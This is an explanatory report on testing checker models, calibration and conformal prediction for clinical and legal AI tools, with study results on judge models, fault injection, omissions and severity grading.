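The ordinary judge looks surprisingly good here, but it may not have been catching omissions. The 87 notes averaged more than three verified errors each, so the judge could have flagged many of them for a false statement instead. The pipeline's flags are easier to interpret because they name a fact. In a rough comparison of the wording, at least one named fact matched the verified omission in 34 of the 45 notes that the pipeline flagged correctly.

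With a new threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the notes without one. The researchers chose this threshold using the same notes, so the judge would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The original threshold's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital that changed scribes would have to reset the threshold.

### Judging what an agent did

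A judge model can review an agent's actions as well as what it wrote. Ghafouri tested how much this helps by planting known faults in correct runs, a technique called fault injection. The runs came from MedAgentBench, a simulated record system in which agents look up results and place orders for 100 patients. She started with 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one fault each. Six open-weight judge models, which anyone can download, then reviewed every run.

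Ghafouri measures discrimination differently from Fox and colleagues. She subtracts the share of correct originals that a judge flags from the share of their faulty copies that it flags, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the averages when the prompt asked judges to examine each step:

| What the judge sees | Fault leaves the final answer unchanged | Fault changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
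|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's lookups and orders | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that sees only the answer cannot detect a fault that leaves the answer unchanged, because the run looks identical to one without the fault. Surprisingly, these judges did no better when the fault changed the answer. With a more general prompt, they flagged 56% of correct runs, so reporting only that they flag "more than half of unsafe runs" would be accurate but useless.

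When the judge saw the full record, including the agent's reasoning, overall discrimination reached 0.75. Most of the reduction in false alarms came from the record system's responses, which let the judge compare a reported value with the real one. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. A vendor that gives its judge the agent's explanation but not the underlying data is probably giving it the less useful evidence.

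Sometimes a judge found the fault and still approved the run. Ghafouri examined 40 wrong "safe" verdicts on misreported values, and in nine of them the judge's explanation stated that the value contradicted the record. A deployer can look for such cases by reading a sample of the explanations.

### Medical training and the gravest faults

Medical training did not make a better judge. MedGemma 27B, which Google tuned for medicine, had a discrimination of 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size. MedGemma also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Nine cases are too few to estimate a reliable miss rate, but a hospital would expect a medical model to catch an overdose that large.

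The order reversed in Huang and colleagues' test of claims against search results, where MedGemma caught 16.3% of the errors clinicians had flagged and Gemma 3 caught 8.1%. A medical label is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will be the better judge for a particular task.

One of Ghafouri's results seems to contradict the idea that checkers miss the most dangerous errors. Discrimination was 0.16 higher for errors that could cause permanent harm or death than for the rest. But there were only 12 such errors, and nine were tenfold overdoses, which most judges find easy because the number looks wrong. The harm levels also came from fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed.

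The results are less reassuring at the next level down, which covers faults that could cause temporary harm and require treatment. A majority of the judges missed 18 faults in the top two levels, all of them misreported values. How well judges catch dangerous errors therefore depends on the task. They may do well when most of the danger comes from a wrong dose, but may not when it comes from a plausible but false laboratory value.

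### Combining judges with fixed rules

Adding more judges helped little because they tended to miss the same faults. All six together reached a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone. A rule-based check makes different mistakes. Ghafouri's program checked whether the agent had the right patient, looked up the required laboratory result, calculated the correct dose, gave values that appear in the record and placed the orders it reported placing.

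| Planted fault | Runs | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
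| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The combined check, which flagged a run if either the rules or a majority of judges flagged it, caught 97% of the faults. For every fault type except misreported values, one of the two methods caught every case, so the dozen or so missed faults must all be misreported values. The combined check therefore missed roughly one in five misreported values.

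The 97% also comes from a test in which the rules could not raise a false alarm on a correct run, because Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it passed the rule-based check. On a ward, an unusual but sensible order might well break a rule. The test also used only kinds of fault that the program's author already knew about, and real agents may fail in new ways.

Still, Ghafouri's rules found problems that MedAgentBench's own grading program missed. That program accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. Among 587 unaltered runs that it accepted, the rules flagged nine in which the agent was right to place no order but had never looked at the result that would justify that decision.

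Judges caught 95% of the skipped laboratory checks, doing much better than Fox and colleagues' judges did on omissions. This is probably because the tasks were short and made it clear which result the agent needed, whereas a consultation contains dozens of facts and no instructions about which to record. The kidney example falls in between. A judge could see from the agent's record that it never opened the kidney result, but would have to know that nitrofurantoin requires one. A rule requiring a kidney result for that drug would catch the omission.

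### When a judge relies on an incomplete record

Giving a judge the output of another check can make the judge perform worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on answers that cited an outdated document. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced, because the publisher keeps a reliable record of replacements. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old and the new standard, with any direct statement of the replacement removed.

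In one test, the judges also received an entry from a damaged record. The researchers had deleted half the replacements, so the record wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

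Changing "in force" to the accurate wording "no replacement recorded" did not help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete led all but Gemma to catch most of the errors they had started missing, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

Lawyers face a similar problem with citators, which may not yet include a recent decision or amendment. The study did not use statutes or judgments, so the size of the effect in law is unknown. But its results suggest running the lookup and the judge separately and acting on a flag from either. In this test, the lookup would have caught the 24 replacements still in the record, and Gemini caught 23 of the other 24 from the documents alone. The drawback would be the extra false alarms about updated documents.

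### Errors in court judgments

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on finding and correcting errors in Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers took real cases with a single defendant and altered some of the judgments, for example by changing theft to a different offence or setting a fine above the legal maximum. The models had to decide whether each judgment was wrong, identify the type of error and correct it.

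The two legal models did much worse than most general ones. The table also gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct judgments and its accuracy on faulty ones, because the two were not equally common. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | General | 92% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | General | 92% | 84% |
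| GPT-5.1 | General | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | General, small | 66% | 77% |
| Farui-Plus | Legal | 48% | 64% |
| LawLLM-7B | Legal, small | 26% | 54% |

LawLLM-7B could hardly tell correct judgments from faulty ones, while a general model of similar size did far better. A law firm therefore shouldn't assume that a product built on a legal model will be better at finding errors. The result doesn't prove that legal training makes a judge model worse, because LawLLM-7B dates from 2024 and is built on an older model.

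Correcting errors was harder than finding them, and the best model's accuracy was 74%. Models were good at replacing a wrong charge but struggled to add one that the judgment had left out. When a charge is missing, the model has no wrong charge to start from and must identify conduct in the facts that amounts to a separate offence.

Giving Qwen3-Max the text of statutes did not help it. Its detection accuracy fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8% when the researchers added correct statutes to sound reasoning, and from 94.6% to 92.8% when they added wrongly cited statutes to faulty reasoning. A brief that cites the wrong law may therefore be a little harder for a judge model to check if the model is also given the text of that law. All these figures concern charges, prison terms and fines in short judgments, which are much narrower than the arguments in most briefs.

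### Omissions in legal text

The closest legal counterpart to Fox and colleagues' study is *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of true/false questions based on Korean court cases. For example, a model reads a decision and judges whether a summary of it is acceptable. Some summaries contain an invented fact or citation, while others leave out something legally essential. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the answers.

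GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.93 on invented content but only 0.53 on omissions, where the average across 13 models was 0.45. Guessing would score about 0.5 if true and false answers were equally common, so even GPT-5.4 was probably close to chance on omissions. It was the best model overall, with an average of 0.84 across eight kinds of risk, but that average largely hides how poorly it detected omissions.

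One case concerned a mortgage that the Supreme Court of Korea had declared void because a party lacked the mental capacity to agree to it. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that stated this outcome correctly. But the summary left out the evidence of incapacity and the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view, so a lawyer who relied on it would not know how to use the case.

The models had the most trouble detecting missing precedents, with an average F1 of 0.29. They received a list of candidate cases and judged whether a selection from it was right. They often failed to notice that the selection left out a relevant case from the list. A checker looking for contrary authority in a real brief would first have to find the case.

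These results probably understate what current models could do, because the researchers limited each answer to 64 tokens and did not tailor the prompts to individual models. Fox and colleagues' results show how much a larger reasoning budget can change. A model might also have accepted an incomplete summary because every sentence in it was true. The omission scores rest on only 180 judgments from 36 sets of questions, and none involved a lawyer's brief or a contract.

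A judge model can usually agree with human reviewers and still miss important omissions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model that graded answers about Korean statutes agreed with human reviewers 88.3% of the time. Yet it often passed generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the fact that the Ministry of National Defense was the responsible body. It also rejected some good answers because they were more specific than the official one. The model made both mistakes even though it had an official answer to compare with, which a law firm checking its own draft would not have.

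## Confidence scores and statistical guarantees when the domain changes

Checking the answering model's own confidence takes less computation than using a judge model. Many tools answer when this confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstain, either declining to answer or referring the case to a person. Abstention catches errors only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Statistical methods can also use the scores to provide a guarantee, such as that a list of diagnoses will contain the right one for at least 90% of patients. But thresholds and guarantees are both based on past cases, so they can fail when a tool moves to a new hospital, type of document or area of law.

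### Where a confidence score comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the model's token probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question a program can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the confidence. For a longer answer, it can combine the probabilities of all the tokens, but a low score may mean only that there were many ways to word the same answer. Some vendors don't release token probabilities.

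Deployers can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the numbers from models without reasoning were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. When many answers share the same few scores, a small change in the acceptance threshold can accept or reject a large block of them. Stated confidence also depends on who proposed the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received confidence scores close to 0% when they came from a user and up to 60% when they came from the model.

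Agreement between samples can also serve as a confidence score. If eight of ten samples name the same diagnosis, the confidence is 80%. Shared errors limit this score just as they limit voting.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested older models on US exam questions and found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence, though the advantage was small for the best model, GPT-4o. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. A model that could search for evidence got 89.3% of the judgements right, compared with 48.7% for reasoning alone.

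### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of confidence calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a tester sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in band $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}$ is the average confidence. An invented example with 1,000 answers shows the arithmetic:

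| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 84% | 12 points | 6 points |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 74% | | ECE = 10 points |

A tool that accepted every answer in the top confidence band would let through 80 of the 260 errors. ECE doesn't measure this, and it can also miss miscalibration when overconfident and underconfident answers in the same band cancel out.

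### One temperature for several fields

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. Before a model produces probabilities, it has a raw score $z_i$ for each option. A program divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $T$, and then converts them:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose four options have raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of $T=1$ the first option gets a probability of 83%, and at $T=2$ it gets 58%. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the first option stays first. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities fit a set of questions with known answers.

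Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models on medical exam questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned more than 99% confidence to its answers on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. Temperature scaling, with a temperature of 8.7, cut the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.39 to 0.07.

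But a low ECE doesn't make the confidence score useful. The other model, Jais, got only 31% of the Arabic questions right. Scaling cut its ECE from 0.31 to 0.04, mostly by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to chance. The gap between its top two raw scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.58, and scaling can't change that AUC because it divides all the raw scores by the same number.

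A single temperature also can't correct overconfidence in one field and underconfidence in another at the same time. A tool that is always 80% confident might be right 70% of the time in law and 90% in medicine. With equal numbers of questions from each field, it would be right 80% of the time overall, so its pooled ECE would be zero. Raising the temperature would improve calibration in law and worsen it in medicine, and lowering it would do the reverse.

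Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, report a real case. They trained small models to give probabilities for listed options in four fields, then fitted one temperature to a mixture of questions. For their smallest model, the temperature was 1.108:

| Field | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Law | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Medicine | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Finance | 1.50% | 3.06% |
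| Pooled | 1.07% | 0.28% |

Before scaling, the model was overconfident on general questions and about right on medical ones. Scaling left it somewhat overconfident on general questions and made it underconfident in medicine and finance, and these errors partly cancelled in the pooled figure. All these errors are tolerably small, but a vendor that reported only the pooled ECE would understate the error in every field by at least a factor of four. Yan and Guo recommend a separate temperature for each field, which works when the tool can identify a question's field.

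Even medicine may be too broad a domain for a single calibration. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) had GPT-4.1 extract items such as drugs, conditions and findings from two kinds of document. The model was underconfident in most sections of 1,000 US drug labels and overconfident on 100 chest X-ray reports. Its ECE was 0.018 on the labels and 0.147 on the reports. A temperature fitted to the labels would therefore tend to make the X-ray scores worse.

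The researchers attribute the reversal to the documents. Drug labels follow a standard format, while radiologists write in shorthand and hedge, and the model sometimes recorded a finding as definitely present when the report said it could not be excluded. Differences in grading may also have contributed. Another language model graded the label extractions, whereas the X-ray extractions had to match physicians' annotations exactly, so slightly different wording counted as an error.

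### How confident current models are when they are wrong

GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, is still overconfident on medical questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave it 1,373 exam questions, some of them unanswerable, and asked for a probability for each option. It got 82.7% right but gave at least 90% confidence to 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. A tool that withheld answers below 90% confidence would have let three-quarters of the errors through. Answers given 80% to 90% confidence were right only 41% of the time.

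The researchers compared GPT-6 Sol with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for listed options instead of writing text. Jev's expected calibration error was 0.063, compared with 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol, and only 48 of its 346 errors had a confidence of 90% or more. Yet its better calibration gave it no advantage for abstention. When each model answered only about half of the questions, the ones it was most confident about, both were right about 94% of the time. Abstention depends on how accurate a model is and how well its scores rank its answers. A threshold set on local cases can make up for scores that are uniformly too high.

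No confidence threshold can make up for a tool's failure to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, Jev gave at least 90% confidence to about a sixth of its answers, and a quarter of those were wrong. GPT-6 Sol was that confident on 71% of the cases, and 9% of those answers were wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found a similar pattern across 31 datasets with an older model, whose confidence was most informative on the tasks it did well. Abstaining when confidence is low is therefore likely to work worst where a tool makes the most mistakes.

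Offering "I don't know" as an option didn't solve the problem. It was the correct answer to 162 of the exam questions, many of them about an organ that doesn't exist, but GPT-6 Sol chose it for only 8.6% of these and Jev for 10.5%. Neither model had been told that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work that the researchers cite, telling GPT-4o this raised its rate from 3.7% to around 50%, so a warning is worth trying.

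The legal equivalent is a search that doesn't turn up the right authority. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used 5,314 passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to pick the holding, or legal ruling, for which the court cited the case. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the correct answer. The table shows four of the ten models:

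| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

The last three are cheap models that ran with minimal reasoning, so they might do better with stronger settings. Even so, all of them often made the same kind of error as in the miscited case, citing a real authority for something the court did not decide.

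Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Many firms would accept that tradeoff, since an extra lookup takes minutes and a wrong citation can lead to sanctions.

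*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer tools on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, including ten about recently changed law, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Accuracy was lowest on those ten, at 50% to 70%. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for putting a breach right, when the amended statute requires 30 days' written notice. Across all 60 scenarios, Meta AI got 19 wrong and rated every one of those answers at least 9, so flagging answers rated below 9 would have caught none of its errors. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven wrong and rated four of those at least 9. The study is small, and its prompt told the tools to rule like a Supreme Court judge, which may have inflated their confidence.

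### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers. It guarantees that the set will contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time, written $1-\alpha$. The actual share is the method's coverage. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

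1. Collect $m$ cases with known answers that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the adjusted quantile, $q$.
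4. For each new case, output every answer whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at most $q$.

Suppose a hospital has 99 past cases and wants 90% coverage. It sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $100\times0.9=90$. If that score is 0.85, the tool lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a breathless patient, the model gives 55% to pneumonia, 25% to heart failure, 12% to a clot in the lung and 8% to asthma. The tool lists pneumonia and heart failure but leaves out the clot, which could kill her, because the method treats every missed diagnosis alike.

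If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of her right diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right diagnosis. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistical pattern.

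When exchangeability holds, the method delivers the coverage it guarantees. Mariya tested it in 24 settings, each time drawing the old and new cases from the same question set, and coverage was always within 0.6 percentage points of the target. But the sets were large. With a 90% target and scaled probabilities, Qwen's sets for English questions contained an average of 2.5 of the four options, and a quarter of them contained all four. Jais's sets averaged 3.4 options. A set with all four options always includes the right answer, but the doctor learns from it only that the model can't help.

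### What a 90% guarantee can hide

The guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have severe kidney disease. If the sets contain the right answer for none of those 100 but for all of the other 900, coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds. A less extreme gap would be harder to notice. If the sets contain the right answer for 882 of the 900 (98%), coverage among the 100 could be as low as 18% and the guarantee would still hold.

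Shrestha and Kim's results on drug labels provide a real example, although their guarantee limits the share of wrong extractions rather than the share of sets that miss the answer. Only 2.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions from the labels were wrong overall, so a limit of 5% let the tool accept all of them without review. But in the section on use in children, 25.7% were wrong. That section supplied fewer than 2% of the extractions, so it hardly affected the overall error rate.

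### When a model moves to another hospital

The whole guarantee can fail when the population changes. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) tested five statistical models, not language models, that predict chronic kidney disease risk from a table of test results. He trained and calibrated them on data from 400 patients at a hospital in Vellore, India, then applied them to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

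| | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with kidney disease | 62.5% | 23.7% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Coverage (target 0.90) | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.21 to 0.25 |

Much of the output would have looked reassuringly certain to a doctor in Boston, because four of the five models gave a single answer for at least 80% of patients. One of the four, a logistic regression, gave every patient a single answer, but its coverage was 23.7%. This matches the share of patients with the disease, so the model would get the same result by labelling everyone as ill. The clearest warning was empty sets, which occur when no answer is probable enough to include. The fifth model, which used XGBoost, gave an empty set to more than half of the Boston patients, compared with about 3% of the Vellore test patients.

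Eniolade blames three things: the disease was much rarer in Boston, seven of the 24 inputs were missing there so he filled them in with typical values from Vellore, and the Vellore data were so easy to classify that the models never had to learn finer distinctions. The two hospitals' data may also have differed in other ways. Eniolade used a formula based on creatinine, a blood measurement, to decide which Boston patients had kidney disease. Creatinine was also one of the models' inputs, so a model that used it sensibly should have done much better than chance.

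This test shows that software can keep producing sets with a nominal 90% guarantee after the guarantee no longer holds. But the test was deliberately harsh and used a small demonstration dataset, so the drop in coverage to between 0.21 and 0.25 doesn't indicate what usually happens when a tool moves to a different hospital. A rise in empty sets may be a warning, but a hospital can measure actual coverage only by checking the sets against the correct answers for some of its own patients.

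### Reweighting old cases

If the new population differs in a known way, a deployer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble it. Suppose the calibration set has 900 younger patients and 100 older ones, but half the patients on the new ward are older. Each older patient in the set then gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$ and each younger one a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$. The deployer sets the threshold from the weighted scores. This threshold is less precise, because the 1,000 weighted cases provide only about as much information as 360 unweighted ones.

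Plain-text questions have no convenient categories like age. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, then give an old question more weight the more it looks like a new one. The method needs a batch of questions from the new domain but not their answers.

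The researchers tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 academic subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on the other. For every model, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model, with the largest gains where the standard method had done worst, and made the prediction sets only modestly larger, but coverage still fell short on some pairs.

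Reweighting assumes that similar questions have similar errors in the old and new domains. This assumption fails when the law changes. A question about breach of contract reads the same before and after an amendment, so the old cases would keep their full weight even though their answers are out of date. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far coverage can fall below the target, but the limit depends on how much the scores differ between domains, which nobody can calculate without correct answers from the new domain.

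Enough of the old cases must also resemble the new ones. If the old cases, once weighted, are equivalent to fewer than nine ordinary cases, a method with a 90% target will put every option in every set, so the sets are safe but don't narrow the choice.

A better confidence score can also reduce the errors caused by a change of domain. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) combined agreement between sampled answers with a measure of how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty at each internal layer. When they calibrated on one subject and tested on another, their answer sets missed the right answer 11.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% for an earlier method, and were smaller. They say this does not restore the guarantee. The score also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial vendors don't provide. The sets contain only answers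 that the model has generated, so no threshold can help when every sample is wrong.

### Guarantees for each group

Calibrating each group separately prevents a large group from hiding failures in a small one. Shrestha and Kim set a separate threshold for each section of the drug labels, again with a limit of 5% wrong:

| Section of the label | Extractions | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% |
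| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% |
| Use in children | 1,954 | 100% |

With a single threshold, the tool would have accepted all of these. The sections that needed the most review are also ones where an error could easily lead to a dangerous prescription.

Separate thresholds work only if the tool can identify which group a case belongs to and the deployer has enough marked cases from that group. A 90% target requires at least nine marked cases per group, and a stable threshold requires many more. The guarantee also covers only the groups that someone has defined. A tool could meet its target for older patients and for patients with kidney disease but still fail for most older patients with kidney disease. Splitting the groups further soon leaves too few cases in each.

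### Limiting a chosen kind of error

A method can limit the errors that matter to the deployer instead of guaranteeing coverage. Shrestha and Kim limited the share of accepted extractions that were wrong. A hospital could instead count severe errors more heavily, and set the weights and the limit according to the consequences of errors in its own task.

On the X-ray reports, the method could not meet a limit of 5%, so it sent every extraction to a person. At 10%, it sent a person 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions but only 19.6% of those from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that was about as good at the task. Llama's confidence scores better separated its right extractions from its wrong ones. A buyer who compared only the two models' accuracy would miss a threefold difference in how many extractions staff must review.

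However, both models exceeded the 10% limit on the test data, where 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted extractions and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. One likely reason is that the researchers chose thresholds that only just met the limit on the calibration data, which left no margin for chance. If 10 of 100 accepted answers are wrong in calibration, the true rate could easily be 15%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a safer rule, which calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. This protects against bad luck in the calibration sample, but it still assumes that new cases resemble those in the calibration data.

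None of these repairs covers an omission, such as the missing kidney check in the nitrofurantoin example, because something the model never wrote has no confidence score. GPT-4.1's extractions matched 85.6% of the items that physicians had marked in the X-ray reports. Most of the rest were missing or wrongly labelled, and a stricter threshold can only remove more extractions.

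## How to calibrate a checker for one clinical or legal task

Thresholds and guarantees hold only for cases like those used to establish them, so a hospital or law firm has to calibrate a checker on its own work. The procedure has seven steps, illustrated here with two invented tasks. In the first, a hospital's AI tool recommends drugs, and a checker selects the recommendations a pharmacist must review before anyone acts on them. In the second, a checker scans a draft brief before filing and flags citations for a lawyer to look up.

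### Step 1: List the errors and grade their severity

The list of errors should come from people who deal with their consequences. Pharmacists know which bad prescriptions they keep intercepting, and litigators know which mistakes opposing counsel tends to find. Each entry has to be specific enough for two people to recognize the same error. For example, "recommends nitrofurantoin without using the latest kidney result" is specific enough, but "unsafe advice" is too vague.

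The deployer also has to choose a unit for counting errors. For most errors in a brief, the natural unit is one citation together with the claim it supports. A missing adverse decision has no citation in the brief, so the firm would have to count these omissions per argument.

For medication errors, a hospital can start from the severity index published by the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022). The index runs from category A (circumstances that could cause an error) to category I (an error that may have contributed to a death). Category B is for errors that did not reach the patient. Under the index, an error of omission does reach the patient, so a hospital can't put a forgotten kidney test in category B.

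The index grades an error by what happened to the patient, so it can't be applied directly to test-set errors, which never reached a patient. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients* describes a method that avoids this problem. Three senior neonatologists assumed that each prescribing error had reached the child, and each chose a category from C to I. They accepted a category if at least two of them had chosen it.

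Nine categories are more than most deployers need. Ghafouri groups them into four levels, which the table combines with invented examples:

| Potential harm | NCC MERP categories | Medication advice | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm or death | G to I | Ten times the right dose of potassium | A missed deadline that ends the claim |
| Temporary harm that needs treatment | E and F | Nitrofurantoin despite failing kidneys | The main authority doesn't support the argument |
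| No harm, or only extra monitoring | C and D | A routine follow-up test left out | Wrong page number for a genuine quotation |
| No plausible effect | A and B | Steps recorded in the wrong order | A slip in citation format |

The legal column is only a suggestion. Neither *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) nor *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) grades citation errors by the harm they cause, so a firm would have to set its own scale.

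### Whether the graders agree

Experts disagree about severity, but written criteria and practice seem to help. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 participants graded 27 scenarios with the NCC MERP index and reached a kappa of 0.61. Kappa rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the index's nine categories into six.

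Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the same clinical details without written criteria agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. Two other models with written criteria reached 0.66. The models and the details also differed between the two tests, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the criteria. But an outside clinician who used the same criteria matched 9 of 12 existing grades exactly and was one level off on the other three.

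Training can improve agreement further. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists practised on the same patient records and discussed their differences. Their kappa for severity was at least 0.76 before they started grading independently and 1.0 a year later. But in *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, pharmacists from many German hospitals still agreed poorly after training on how much their colleagues' interventions mattered. The researchers suggest that the tool may work in small groups with shared standards. A single hospital calibrating a single task fits that description.

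Disagreement about whether anything went wrong is a bigger problem than disagreement about severity. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, two expert teams reached a kappa of 0.85 on severity, for which they had explicit criteria. Their kappa was only 0.24 on whether a drug had harmed the patient and 0.38 on whether the harm was preventable.

Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, found a similar pattern in cancer care. They wrote 500 cases, each proposing a lung cancer treatment that depends on the tumour's genetics. The correct label for each proposal is "supported", "partially supported", "unsupported" or "insufficient information". "Partially supported" means the treatment suits the tumour but an oncologist should review it first, for instance because the patient is very frail.

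Two oncologists labelled 50 of the cases. One agreed with every official label and the other with 34, a kappa of 0.55. The second oncologist recognized 19 of the 20 unsupported treatments but agreed on only 1 of the 10 cases with insufficient information. This oncologist was often willing to judge a treatment from the genetic evidence when information about the patient's general condition or earlier treatment was missing.

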